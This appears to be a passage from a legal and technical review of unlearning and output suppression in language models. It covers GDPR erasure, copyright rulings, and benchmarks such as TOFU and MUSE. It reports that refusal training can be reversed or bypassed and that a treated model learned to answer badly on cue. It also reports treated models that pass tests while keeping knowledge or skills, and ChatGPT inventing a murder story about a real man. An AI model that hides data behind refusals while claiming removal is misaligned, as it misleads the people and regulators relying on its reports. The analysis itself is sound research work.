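All these controls depend on the developer running the model. If the developer publishes the parameters instead, anyone who downloads them gets the memorized text without the filters. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that can reproduce *Harry Potter*, was still being downloaded more than 105,000 times a month in May 2025, the year after its release. No filter that Meta put on its own chatbot would affect those copies.

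A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever downloads the model decides whether to run the filter. Refusals are trained into the parameters, so they are part of the download, but the same person can remove them with further training or use an earlier version without refusals if one is available. If the developer adds a name to the block list after a new complaint, the change doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

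The boundary doesn't exactly match the one between open and closed models. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's parameters, but its block on certain names didn't cover the API. A company that built its own chatbot on the API would have needed its own list to block those names.

The developer of a model that anyone can download has the best opportunity to limit memorization before release. Cooper and colleagues found that models of similar size differ greatly in what they memorize. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that gap comes from training on different books. But models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so deleting duplicates can leave less to extract, even from a copy with no filter.

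## What data-protection and copyright law ask for

A company that blocks Susan's phone number or a song's lyrics must still check whether blocking satisfies the law. European data-protection law treats erasure as the default, but regulators may accept a filter when retraining would be disproportionate to the harm. In copyright rulings a week apart in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions on whether a trained model can itself be an unlawful copy.

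### Erased data and hidden search results

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right to obtain from the controller the erasure of personal data" about them. The controller is the organization that decides why and how to use the data. The right applies in certain cases, such as when a person withdraws consent or the controller had no lawful basis for using the data. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

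The regulation doesn't define erasure or mention AI models. For a stored dataset, it's clear enough that erasure means the controller deletes the row. For a trained model, erasure is closer to removal than to suppression, because hiding something doesn't erase it. But Article 17 doesn't clearly require full removal, because it covers only personal data, and a tiny shift in some parameters may not be data about anybody. Bogen and colleagues think it would be an extreme reading to require deleting an entire model at one person's request, since the model was also trained on the data of thousands of others.

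The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless accepted a form of suppression under the right to erasure. Its 2014 ruling concerned a Spanish man whose name brought up old newspaper notices on Google about the sale of his property to pay debts. Google had to remove the links from the results for his name, but the newspaper could leave the notices online. The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, later fined Google for hiding such links only on its European sites. In 2019, the court held that EU law didn't require Google to hide them worldwide, but did require it to hide them on its sites for all EU countries, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the name.

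In the definition of suppression, the unwanted outputs T are the links, and the range of prompts X is searches for the person's name made from within the EU. The limit τ is above zero because a few people will still reach the links even when a measure seriously discourages them.

An AI developer could cite this ruling in defence of a filter, but the comparison is weak. Google was linking to pages that other people had published, sometimes with a right to keep them online, whereas a developer trained the model and controls its parameters. The ruling doesn't establish that a controller told to erase data may keep it as long as nobody sees it.

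### When a model contains personal data

Article 17 can apply to a model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test for this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though they look nothing like the original records. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of getting such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it. Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

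An output filter lowers only the likelihood that queries to the model will produce personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that measures aimed at outputs may not prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model, and that regulators should consider such access even when the developer has added safeguards. The outcome of their assessment can depend on who has the model, and a regulator may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

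The test therefore requires more than suppression, and some treatments described earlier would probably fail it. If a fine-tuned model stops outputting a person's address but outputs it again after someone rounds the parameters to 4 bits, a regulator could hardly call the address inaccessible, because such rounding is routine. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks.

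But the test doesn't require removal either. Suppose the hospital group's classifier has learned a little from each of a million patients, and nobody can extract anything about any of them. The model is anonymous, so the GDPR doesn't apply to the influence each patient's record has on its parameters. A patient who withdraws her record can have the row deleted from the dataset but can't demand a new model.

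If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. Regulators can still fine the company for the training or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. In deciding, they can consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

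Filters can also affect whether a company may use personal data in the first place. Many developers rely on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can help a developer pass this balancing test. It also lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data after training, without ranking one above the other.

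### Retraining first and filters second

CNIL ranks retraining above filtering. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it calls retraining the most effective technique because it erases data "at the heart of the model", while filters work "without deleting data from the model itself". CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) makes retraining the default for any model that isn't anonymous, provided the developer still has the training data.

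A developer can collect erasure requests and handle them in one retraining. The GDPR normally gives it a month to respond, with two more months for complex or numerous requests. If the next training run is further away than that, a filter can keep the data out of the model's outputs until then. After retraining, the developer should give its customers the new version and, where necessary, require them by contract to use it, because customers who keep the old model still have the data.

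The default does not apply when retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the cost of retraining, and gives two examples. In the first, a large language model correctly describes the jobs of public figures, and one of them asks to be erased. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the second, a model built for insurers reveals how much a person received for a claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person never objected to being in the training data.

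For large language models, this exception may well matter more than the default. A single request will rarely justify retraining, so most people whose requests succeed can expect a filter until the next version of the model. CNIL accepts a filter only if the developer shows that it is effective and users can't get around it. Few of the filters and refusals described earlier would meet that standard against a determined user. CNIL also warns that techniques are improving, so a developer may later have to grant a request that it can now refuse.

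A filter that blocks names can also reveal who has objected. If a chatbot discusses everybody in a town except one person, a user can guess that she complained and that the model was trained on data about her. CNIL therefore prefers general rules, such as detecting and masking personal data in any output that doesn't need it. If a developer has to use a list of names, it should keep the list secure and check whether the filter makes it easier to identify people in the training data.

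Under the guidance, a developer that doesn't need to identify people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to answer future requests. Deleting the dataset is often good for privacy, but the developer can then no longer retrain the model with one person's records removed. The best remaining option for that person may be a filter on the model's outputs.

CNIL also distinguishes the model from the system around it. Even if a model contains personal data, strong suppression can sometimes take the use of the system outside the GDPR. The developer would have to keep anyone from obtaining the model and test the system's protections with systematic attacks. These are one regulator's recommendations, and a court could read the GDPR differently.

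### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that show how hard these rules are to apply to false statements. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also block everything else about him.

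The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay". Removal would not help Holmen, just as it would not have helped Brian Hood, because presumably no web page said that Holmen had killed his children. The public figure wanted ChatGPT to give the correct date or none but still be able to talk about him, so blocking his name would not meet his request.

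By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the murder story. noyb argued that suppressing the story wasn't enough, because a company can't hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. Yet noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop inaccurate results. Experiments on fine-tuned models show that fine-tuning may also only suppress the story.

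noyb's argument also assumes that the parameters hold the false story in some form. They may not. The model could have assembled it afresh from a name, a town and the usual shape of a crime report. CNIL recognizes that an output can come from correlations in other data instead of a memorized record, but still treats a harmful false statement as a reason for someone to object. If the story exists only when the model generates it, then preventing the output deals with the whole problem. Showing that would require tests on the old model without its web search.

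The Austrian regulator passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI had named its Irish company as the provider of ChatGPT in Europe. In March 2025, the Irish regulator said it was still handling the case.

### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let developers process "special categories" of personal data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, when building and running AI, on certain conditions. Dentists' representatives reproduce the proposed text in a paper by CED (2026), the Council of European Dentists. It has three steps:

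1. The developer takes measures to avoid collecting or using such data.
2. If it still finds some in a dataset or a model, it "shall remove such data".
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must "effectively protect" the data "from being used to produce outputs", and from being disclosed or made available to others.

The proposal therefore prefers removal to protection. But the Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer a model. Retraining a large language model would probably count. Developers would then have to remove sensitive data from datasets, but for finished models they would usually have to protect the data instead.

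That step could still be demanding. For a published model, a filter that users can leave out wouldn't satisfy the natural meaning of the words. The phrase "used to produce outputs" may require even more, because a medical record can influence an answer without appearing in it, and an output filter can't stop that. Read literally, the phrase would require something close to removal in the very cases where removal is too difficult. Lawmakers more likely meant that the data shouldn't appear in outputs, but the text doesn't state this.

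The duty to remove also begins only when the developer "identifies" sensitive data, so a developer could avoid it by never looking. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, recommends treating the three steps as an obligation throughout a system's life. Holmen wouldn't benefit with or without that change, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions separately from the special categories of data.

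These changes were still proposals on 10 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council, which represents the EU's member states, had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, with extra safeguards for the use of sensitive data. Talks could begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. A related part of the package on AI rules had already passed in June, so reports that "the omnibus" has become law can be misleading.

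The Council's text would also presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, according to noyb's account in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. This presumption would make it harder for people to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, although they could still object for reasons particular to their own situation.

### Orders to delete a whole model

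In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes made companies delete an entire model rather than remove particular data from it. In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures for face recognition, to delete models "developed in whole or in part using" their biometric data. It obtained similar terms from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in 2022, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in 2023. Deletion ends the data's influence on that model, and a regulator can check it more easily than a claim of unlearning. But deletion is drastic for a model trained on data from millions of people, most of it lawfully obtained. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue in *Forget Me Not?* (2026) that regulators should match the remedy to the harm, with full deletion for severe cases and targeted unlearning for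 lesser ones.

### Memorized lyrics as copies

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

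On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled mostly for GEMA. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that this was itself a copy. EU copyright law covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". The court held that it didn't matter that the lyrics were stored as probabilities spread over the model's parameters, because a work can be fixed in a form that people need a machine to perceive. It also found that the outputs were further infringements and that OpenAI was responsible for them.

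EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made to prepare a training dataset. It didn't extend the exception to lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping a whole text goes beyond extracting information from it.

On the court's reasoning, a developer who only blocks the lyrics stops the infringement in the outputs but still infringes because the model contains a copy. The developer needs a model that no longer holds the lyrics in reproducible form. Retraining without them could achieve this, but another method might too, since the court's reasoning doesn't require the parameters to match those of a retrained model. Retraining might not be enough if quotations and near-copies stay in the data.

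Blocking could still make a case like this harder to prove while leaving the infringement in place. The court inferred from the models' outputs that they contained the lyrics. If ChatGPT had refused every request for lyrics, GEMA would have needed another way to show this, such as access to the models' parameters or output probabilities. The judgment wasn't final, and OpenAI appealed. A Hungarian court has also referred questions about chatbots and copyright to the EU's Court of Justice, in a case between the publisher Like Company and Google.

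### A model that stored no pictures

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped much of its copyright case. It dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about the outputs partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, and this suppression had already given Getty what it could have won over those pictures.

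Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available for download there. Under British law, an infringing copy is an article whose making infringed copyright, or would have if it had been made in the UK. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". Training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's parameters, but that alone didn't make the model a copy of the pictures.

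The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had found whole lyrics in the models, while the London case proceeded on the basis that the model stored none of Getty's pictures. The claims also came under different statutes. The London judgment is therefore little help to the developer of a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. It does help a developer whose model has learned from a work without memorizing it, because that developer can defeat this kind of claim without removing the work's influence from the parameters. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

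American courts have given more weight to what users receive. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, so the company didn't need the authors' permission. The authors hadn't alleged that users received copies, and he noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users so that "no infringing output ever reached the users". He said infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic later settled the authors' remaining claim, about its library of pirated books, for $1.5 billion. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

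Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Richard Kadrey's case against Meta. He ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, which included tests that could extract no more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books from its Llama models. A similar test might have extracted far more of *Harry Potter*. Suppression can therefore support a fair-use defence in the United States, but under the Munich ruling the copy inside the model would still have infringed copyright. All of these rulings come from trial courts.

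### Using retraining to prove copying

A copyright owner usually has to show that a disputed text derives from the work, because somebody who independently writes the same words hasn't copied them. Retraining the model without the work seems to offer a direct test. If the retrained model no longer produces the text, the work caused it, and if it still does, something else did.

The idea is sound if one states it carefully. Let W be every copy of the work in the training data D, x a prompt and y the disputed text. The effect of the work on the output is

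$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x)=y]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus W)}[f(x)=y],$$

where *f* is a model produced by the training procedure A. This is Feldman's memorization score with a whole set of documents in place of a single example, and the output in dispute in place of that example's recorded answer. The simple test goes wrong if W leaves out some of the copies, or if one model on each side stands in for the probabilities.

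Suppose a songwriter finds that a model trained on the lyrics page of her website. The developer retrains without that page, the new model still recites the chorus, and the developer claims that the page made no difference. That may be true of each page that contains the chorus, as with the song found in 147 documents, but the model still learned her words from those pages. A similar problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. If courts asked only whether the house would have survived without one of the fires, both people who started them would escape blame, so courts have used other tests of causation in such cases. For copyright, the developer has to remove all copies of the song together, including quotations and altered versions.

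Deleting more text makes a model's failures harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues' strictest filter deleted 31% of the training text. A model trained on the rest might fail to produce a chorus because the song was missing from its training text, or because it is worse at predicting text in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require another model, trained after deleting a similar amount of unrelated text.

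Even when W is complete, a single retraining is weak evidence because training involves randomness. Suppose 70% of models trained with the song would recite the chorus. Among models trained without it, the share might be 40% if the song matters, but would stay at 70% if it doesn't. One model retrained without the song would then have a 60% chance of failing to recite the chorus if the song matters and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Few judges would find a failure convincing on its own when it is only twice as likely if the song matters. An expert would need about 40 models trained with the song and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

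An expert could reduce that number by measuring the exact probability each model gives to the chorus, instead of recording only whether the model recites it. It would also help to start paired models from the same parameters and feed them the remaining data in the same order, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with their single pair. But only someone with the training data and a lot of computing power could run the test, and in most lawsuits that is the developer being sued.

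Courts can often decide without evidence from retraining. The Munich judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced them by chance. Cooper and colleagues' test on a novel published after the models' training supports that kind of inference. The inference is weaker for short or repetitive text, such as the repeated lines of The Weeknd's *Drive*, which models could continue without having trained on the song. In a dispute over a single such line, retraining could provide evidence that the output alone can't, but the effect would probably be small, so the expert would need even more models to detect it.

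## Choosing a test that matches the claim

An expert who retrains a model to prove copying compares two models, but most tests of unlearning use only one. Researchers ask the treated model questions about the forgotten material and count the correct answers. A low count is evidence of suppression, at least for the questions they asked. It isn't evidence of removal unless they also know how a model retrained without the material would score.

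### Why the lowest score can be the wrong one

Suppose a developer wants to remove a set of documents and writes 100 questions about them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Correct answers out of 100 | Difference from the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 68 |
| Retrained reference | 12 | 0 |
| Model trained to refuse | 0 | 12 |

The retrained reference gets 12 right because other documents contain some of the answers and it guesses a few more. The refusing model has the lowest score, so it would rank first if a lower score counted as better forgetting. But it doesn't behave like the reference, which tries to answer and is usually wrong. Anyone could tell the two models apart by asking each a few questions. The refusing model may also still hold all 80 answers in its parameters.

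Matching the reference's total isn't enough either. If the developer trained the original model to refuse 85 of the questions, and it answered the other 15 as accurately as before, it would also get 12 right. A useful test has to compare the two models' responses to each question, including their wrong answers and the probabilities they assign.

### TOFU and the truth ratio

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison practical by using invented facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, briefly trained existing models on all 200, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the models' original training data didn't include these authors, the researchers could produce a retrained reference model by repeating only the brief extra training, leaving out the authors to be forgotten.

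Word overlap is a poor basis for comparing the models. A common measure, ROUGE-L recall, gives the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. One correct answer in TOFU is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". An answer that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, while "I don't know the answer" scores 0.1. Llama-2-7B averaged 0.36 before training on any of the authors, so a score near zero suggests that a treated model does not behave like one that was never trained on the data.

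Maini and colleagues instead measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to wrong ones. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the right answer and A a set of five wrong answers with the same form. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. If it gives them all about the same probability, the ratio is about 1. The formula uses a paraphrase of the right answer because the model trained on the original's exact wording, which may have inflated that wording's probability.

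The researchers calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the treated model and once with the reference. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two sets of results:

$$D=\max_r\left|F_{\text{treated}}(r)-F_{\text{reference}}(r)\right|.$$

Here F(r) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of r or less. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models' ratios followed the same distribution. TOFU's "forget quality" is this p-value, so a high number means the test found no clear difference from the reference.

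The test can detect training on the forget set. For two versions of Llama-2-7B, one trained on all 200 authors and the other on 180, the p-value on the 20 omitted authors was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But a high p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, especially with a small forget set. With the 40 questions on two authors, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4, which would count as a pass. With the 400 questions on 20 authors, the same gap gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

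Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. With two authors to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some did with larger forget sets, but only after the models had become unusable. A broken model can pass the test because, like the reference model, it doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones about the forgotten authors. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with a score for general usefulness, the harmonic mean of nine results, which drops sharply if any one is poor. Eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

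Later results are better but harder to interpret. Lizzo and Heck report that their method, UNLEARN, kept the p-value above 0.1 for all three sizes of forget set with almost no loss of usefulness. However, they describe forget quality as a comparison with the *original* model, in which case a high value would mean that nothing had changed. This may only be a slip in the description, since the benchmark's definition, which *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) restates, uses the retrained model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the calculation uses the original answer or a paraphrase. Yoon and colleagues point to several papers that use TOFU's questions without comparing against its retrained model, and instead count a failure to reproduce the answer as success.

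Other experiments on the same authors suggest a further check. Ren and colleagues describe a study that compared a treated model's internal activity on questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, and authors it had never trained on. A model that had lost the forgotten authors should process questions about them like questions about unknown authors. Instead, the questions about retained and unknown authors stayed close together, and those about forgotten authors formed a separate cluster. When the researchers put a question about a forgotten author and an ordinary question in the same prompt, the model often failed on the ordinary one too. It had apparently learned to treat the forgotten authors as a signal to answer badly, which retraining without them would not teach.

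### MUSE's two kinds of score

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They chose models with 7 billion parameters that hadn't been trained on that text, trained them on it, and made a retrained reference for each. Three of the benchmark's six criteria cover what someone who asks for deletion wants, which is that the model doesn't reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three cover what the developer wants, which is that the model keeps its other knowledge and that the method can handle large forget sets and successive requests.

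Only the criterion about revealing the training data measures distance from the retrained reference. The criteria for reproducing text and answering questions use ROUGE, where lower scores are better. The table gives some results for the news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Reproduces forgotten articles | Answers questions on forgotten articles | Answers questions on retained articles |
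|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other outputs | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Version of the *Who's Harry Potter?* method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

These measured results follow the same pattern as the invented example. Gradient ascent gets a perfect score of zero on both forgetting criteria, although the reference scores well above zero on each. It does so by wrecking the model, which can no longer answer questions about the retained articles. The version of the *Who's Harry Potter?* method comes within about a point of the reference on reproducing text, but it scores 12 points too low on questions about the forgotten articles and 27 points too low on questions about the retained ones.

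Lee and colleagues do say that an ideal treated model would behave like the retrained model, and they publish the retrained model's scores, so readers can calculate how far each treated model is from it. The problem is counting any score below the retrained model's as a success. The criteria for large and repeated requests measure how much useful knowledge a model loses, so they test whether a method is practical, not whether it removes the data's influence. Researchers sometimes skip these criteria, as in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024).

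### What membership inference can show

MUSE's remaining criterion uses membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. A positive result can do harm even if the text itself is never revealed. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a woman's record was in the data also learns her diagnosis.

Models usually give higher probabilities to text they trained on. The attack in MUSE, Min-K% Prob, looks at the least probable tokens in a passage, because a passage from the training data tends to contain fewer very improbable ones. The researchers run it on forgotten articles and on similar articles that the model never trained on, and summarize how well it separates them with a number called the AUC. On MUSE's scale, 0.5 is no better than chance. Near 0, the forgotten articles stand out because they are unusually probable,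 and near 1 because they are unusually improbable. The privacy score is the percentage difference from the reference:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=100\times\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{treated}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference had an AUC of 0.47 on the news articles, and the original model's was close to 0, which gives a PrivLeak of −99.8. The *Who's Harry Potter?* version scored 109.6, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99. It assigned the forgotten articles such low probabilities that the attack could identify them almost perfectly. A probability that is too low therefore reveals that a text was in the training data, just as one that is too high does. A test that counts every drop in probability as an improvement would not detect this problem.

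A model can also score well even if the data's influence hasn't been removed. Gradient ascent scored 5.2, just outside the passing range of −5 to 5, probably because the ruined model gave similar probabilities to all the articles. *GROM* (2026) reports a better result, a PrivLeak of −3.80 from a quick edit to four of the model's layers, along with the best overall score among the methods it compared. But the procedure for choosing those layers is designed to suppress tokens, and passing one attack doesn't make the model equivalent to a retrained one. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that Min-K% Prob results can vary widely with the sample of text. The forgotten and comparison texts have to be similar, too. If all the forgotten articles dated from one month and the others from the next, the attack might only detect a change in the news.

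Passing a membership inference test also doesn't show that a model has lost a concept. Suppose 10,000 papers in the training data cover a dangerous subject and the developer removes the influence of 100. Membership inference on those 100 might find nothing, which is the right result for untraining them. But the model could still retain knowledge of the subject from the other 9,900, and Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the same attack might succeed on those. A developer worried about a dangerous behavior should test for it directly. Triantafillou and colleagues consider membership inference the wrong test for this purpose because it checks for the influence of particular documents.

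### Benchmarks with no retrained model

*RWKU* (2024) tests whether models can forget 200 famous people. Its 13,131 prompts about them include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and 6,984 attempts to trick the model into answering. These prompts cover far more ways of asking than most tests do, so a low score on them is fairly good evidence of suppression. Another 11,379 prompts check for damage to related knowledge.

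RWKU has no retrained reference, and one would be hard to make. The benchmark uses famous people because many models already know about them, so a reference would have to be trained without any page that mentions the person. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and expect deletion requests to come mostly from people who appear in only a few documents. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge have no retrained reference either.

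Testing a claim of suppression requires enough attempts to elicit the blocked output, but no reference. Ren and colleagues cite research criticizing tests that look only at a model's most probable reply, because those tests will never detect an answer that appears in 1% of replies. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt produces a disclosure in fewer than one in 1,000 replies, a tester needs about 3,000 sampled replies without one. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, and either result covers only the prompt tested.

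Stronger attacks bring the opposite risk. Some adjust the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model until it produces the desired answer. Ren and colleagues report that such attacks can make a model produce information it never trained on, because the attack itself supplies the answer. A tester would then wrongly accuse a developer of hiding data. Running the same attack on a reference model that never had the information would reveal the mistake, so a reference model helps testers interpret failures as well as passes.

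### Skills learned from deleted data

A model can learn skills from its training data as well as facts or sentences. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a "derived capability". In their example, a company trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. The company's model gets better at mathematics, and the competitor then demands that the company remove the influence of those solutions.

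The company could train its model to refuse every problem in the disputed dataset. Any test based on those problems would show complete forgetting, yet the model would keep the improvement the company had no right to. The proper test compares the treated model with a reference model retrained without the solutions, using new mathematical problems. Suppose the original model solves 60% of them and the reference model solves 40%. If the treated model still solves 60%, the influence remains. A score of 40% is consistent with removal, while a score of 20% means the treatment has damaged skills that the model learned from other data.

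Yoon and colleagues accept that a developer who promises removal must therefore give up whatever the data contributed, including skills that customers like. A method designed to keep those skills may be useful, but it doesn't remove the data's influence. Unlike in an ordinary check that a model still works well, a high score in the test on new problems can be a sign that removal failed.

Poisoned data is convenient for studying this because an attacker plants it to cause a particular behavior, which researchers can count. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 whose forget sets contained only poisoned examples. Existing methods often failed to remove the behavior across several kinds of attack and model. These failures are evidence against the methods even where the models no longer repeat the examples.

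### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely defined dataset, with a retrained model as the standard. They would call other aims suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. Their best argument is that a paper may begin with people's right to have their data deleted and end by reporting that word overlap fell to zero, and readers will naturally take that result as an answer to the problem. When benchmarks reward models for not answering, researchers also have a reason to develop methods that stop models from answering.

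Nobody can retrain the largest models for every paper, but Yoon and colleagues argue that this difficulty doesn't change the goal. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the disputed data entered training, and state how it differs from the real reference. The differences can be large. A saved copy, for example, lacks everything the model learned afterwards, not only the disputed data, so a difference between it and the treated model may have nothing to do with the forget set.

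Critics can also argue that a retrained model is the wrong target because it may still give the unwanted answer or replace true facts about a person with invented ones. Yoon and colleagues agree that both can happen, but say that preventing them is a different goal from removal and that developers who have this goal should state it.

Ren and colleagues keep both goals under "unlearning" and separate them by intention. This fits how people already use the word and encourages developers to identify which goal an application needs before choosing a method. A hospital with a deletion request and a chatbot company with a harmful-content policy can use the same survey. But the label "removal-intended" may reassure people who don't realize it describes only the designers' aim.

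Yoon and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep "unlearning" as the general word and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", but they insist that each qualifier also determine what counts as evidence. That condition matters more than the choice of word, because researchers disagree about the word even when they share the concern. A developer who claims to have "unlearned" a dataset would be using the term correctly by Yoon and colleagues' definition, but Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining".

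Others think it's enough for a model not to answer. If the harm comes from people seeing an address, a stolen passage or dangerous instructions, blocking that output prevents the harm, whatever the parameters contain. Ren and colleagues say that suppression can even be the better choice when it meets the practical need, and Yoon and colleagues agree that it is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Supporters of removal reply that tests cover a limited set of prompts, that later training or compression can undo the suppression, and that a model can keep a skill even when it no longer gives the answers.

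The strength of that reply depends on the case. If a chatbot runs on its developer's own servers and must not reveal a home address, the limited range of prompts is a serious worry, but the developer can retest the model after every change, and no skill is involved. A refusal to answer the same problems does almost nothing for the competitor whose solutions the company took.

### Tests for common claims

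A developer can avoid most of this confusion by stating its claim, the comparison model and the test it used. The table covers claims about finished models. For the first claim, records of the training process can add evidence that no output test provides.

| Claim | Reference model | Suitable test | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| These documents no longer influence the model | Models retrained without them, preferably several | Compare answers and probabilities question by question; add membership inference and relearning tests | That the parameters match, or that the developer found every copy |
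| The model has lost this concept | A model trained without any example of the concept | Questions and examples from outside the forget set, in many forms; relearning tests on separate facts | That a user can't teach the concept again or supply it in a prompt |
| The model has lost a skill that it gained from this data | A model retrained without the data | New problems that require the skill | That other skills or habits from the data are gone |
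| The model can't recite this work | None needed, but a similar work published after training is a useful control | Probability of exact and near-exact continuations throughout the work | That longer prompts won't bring it out, or that the work has no other influence |
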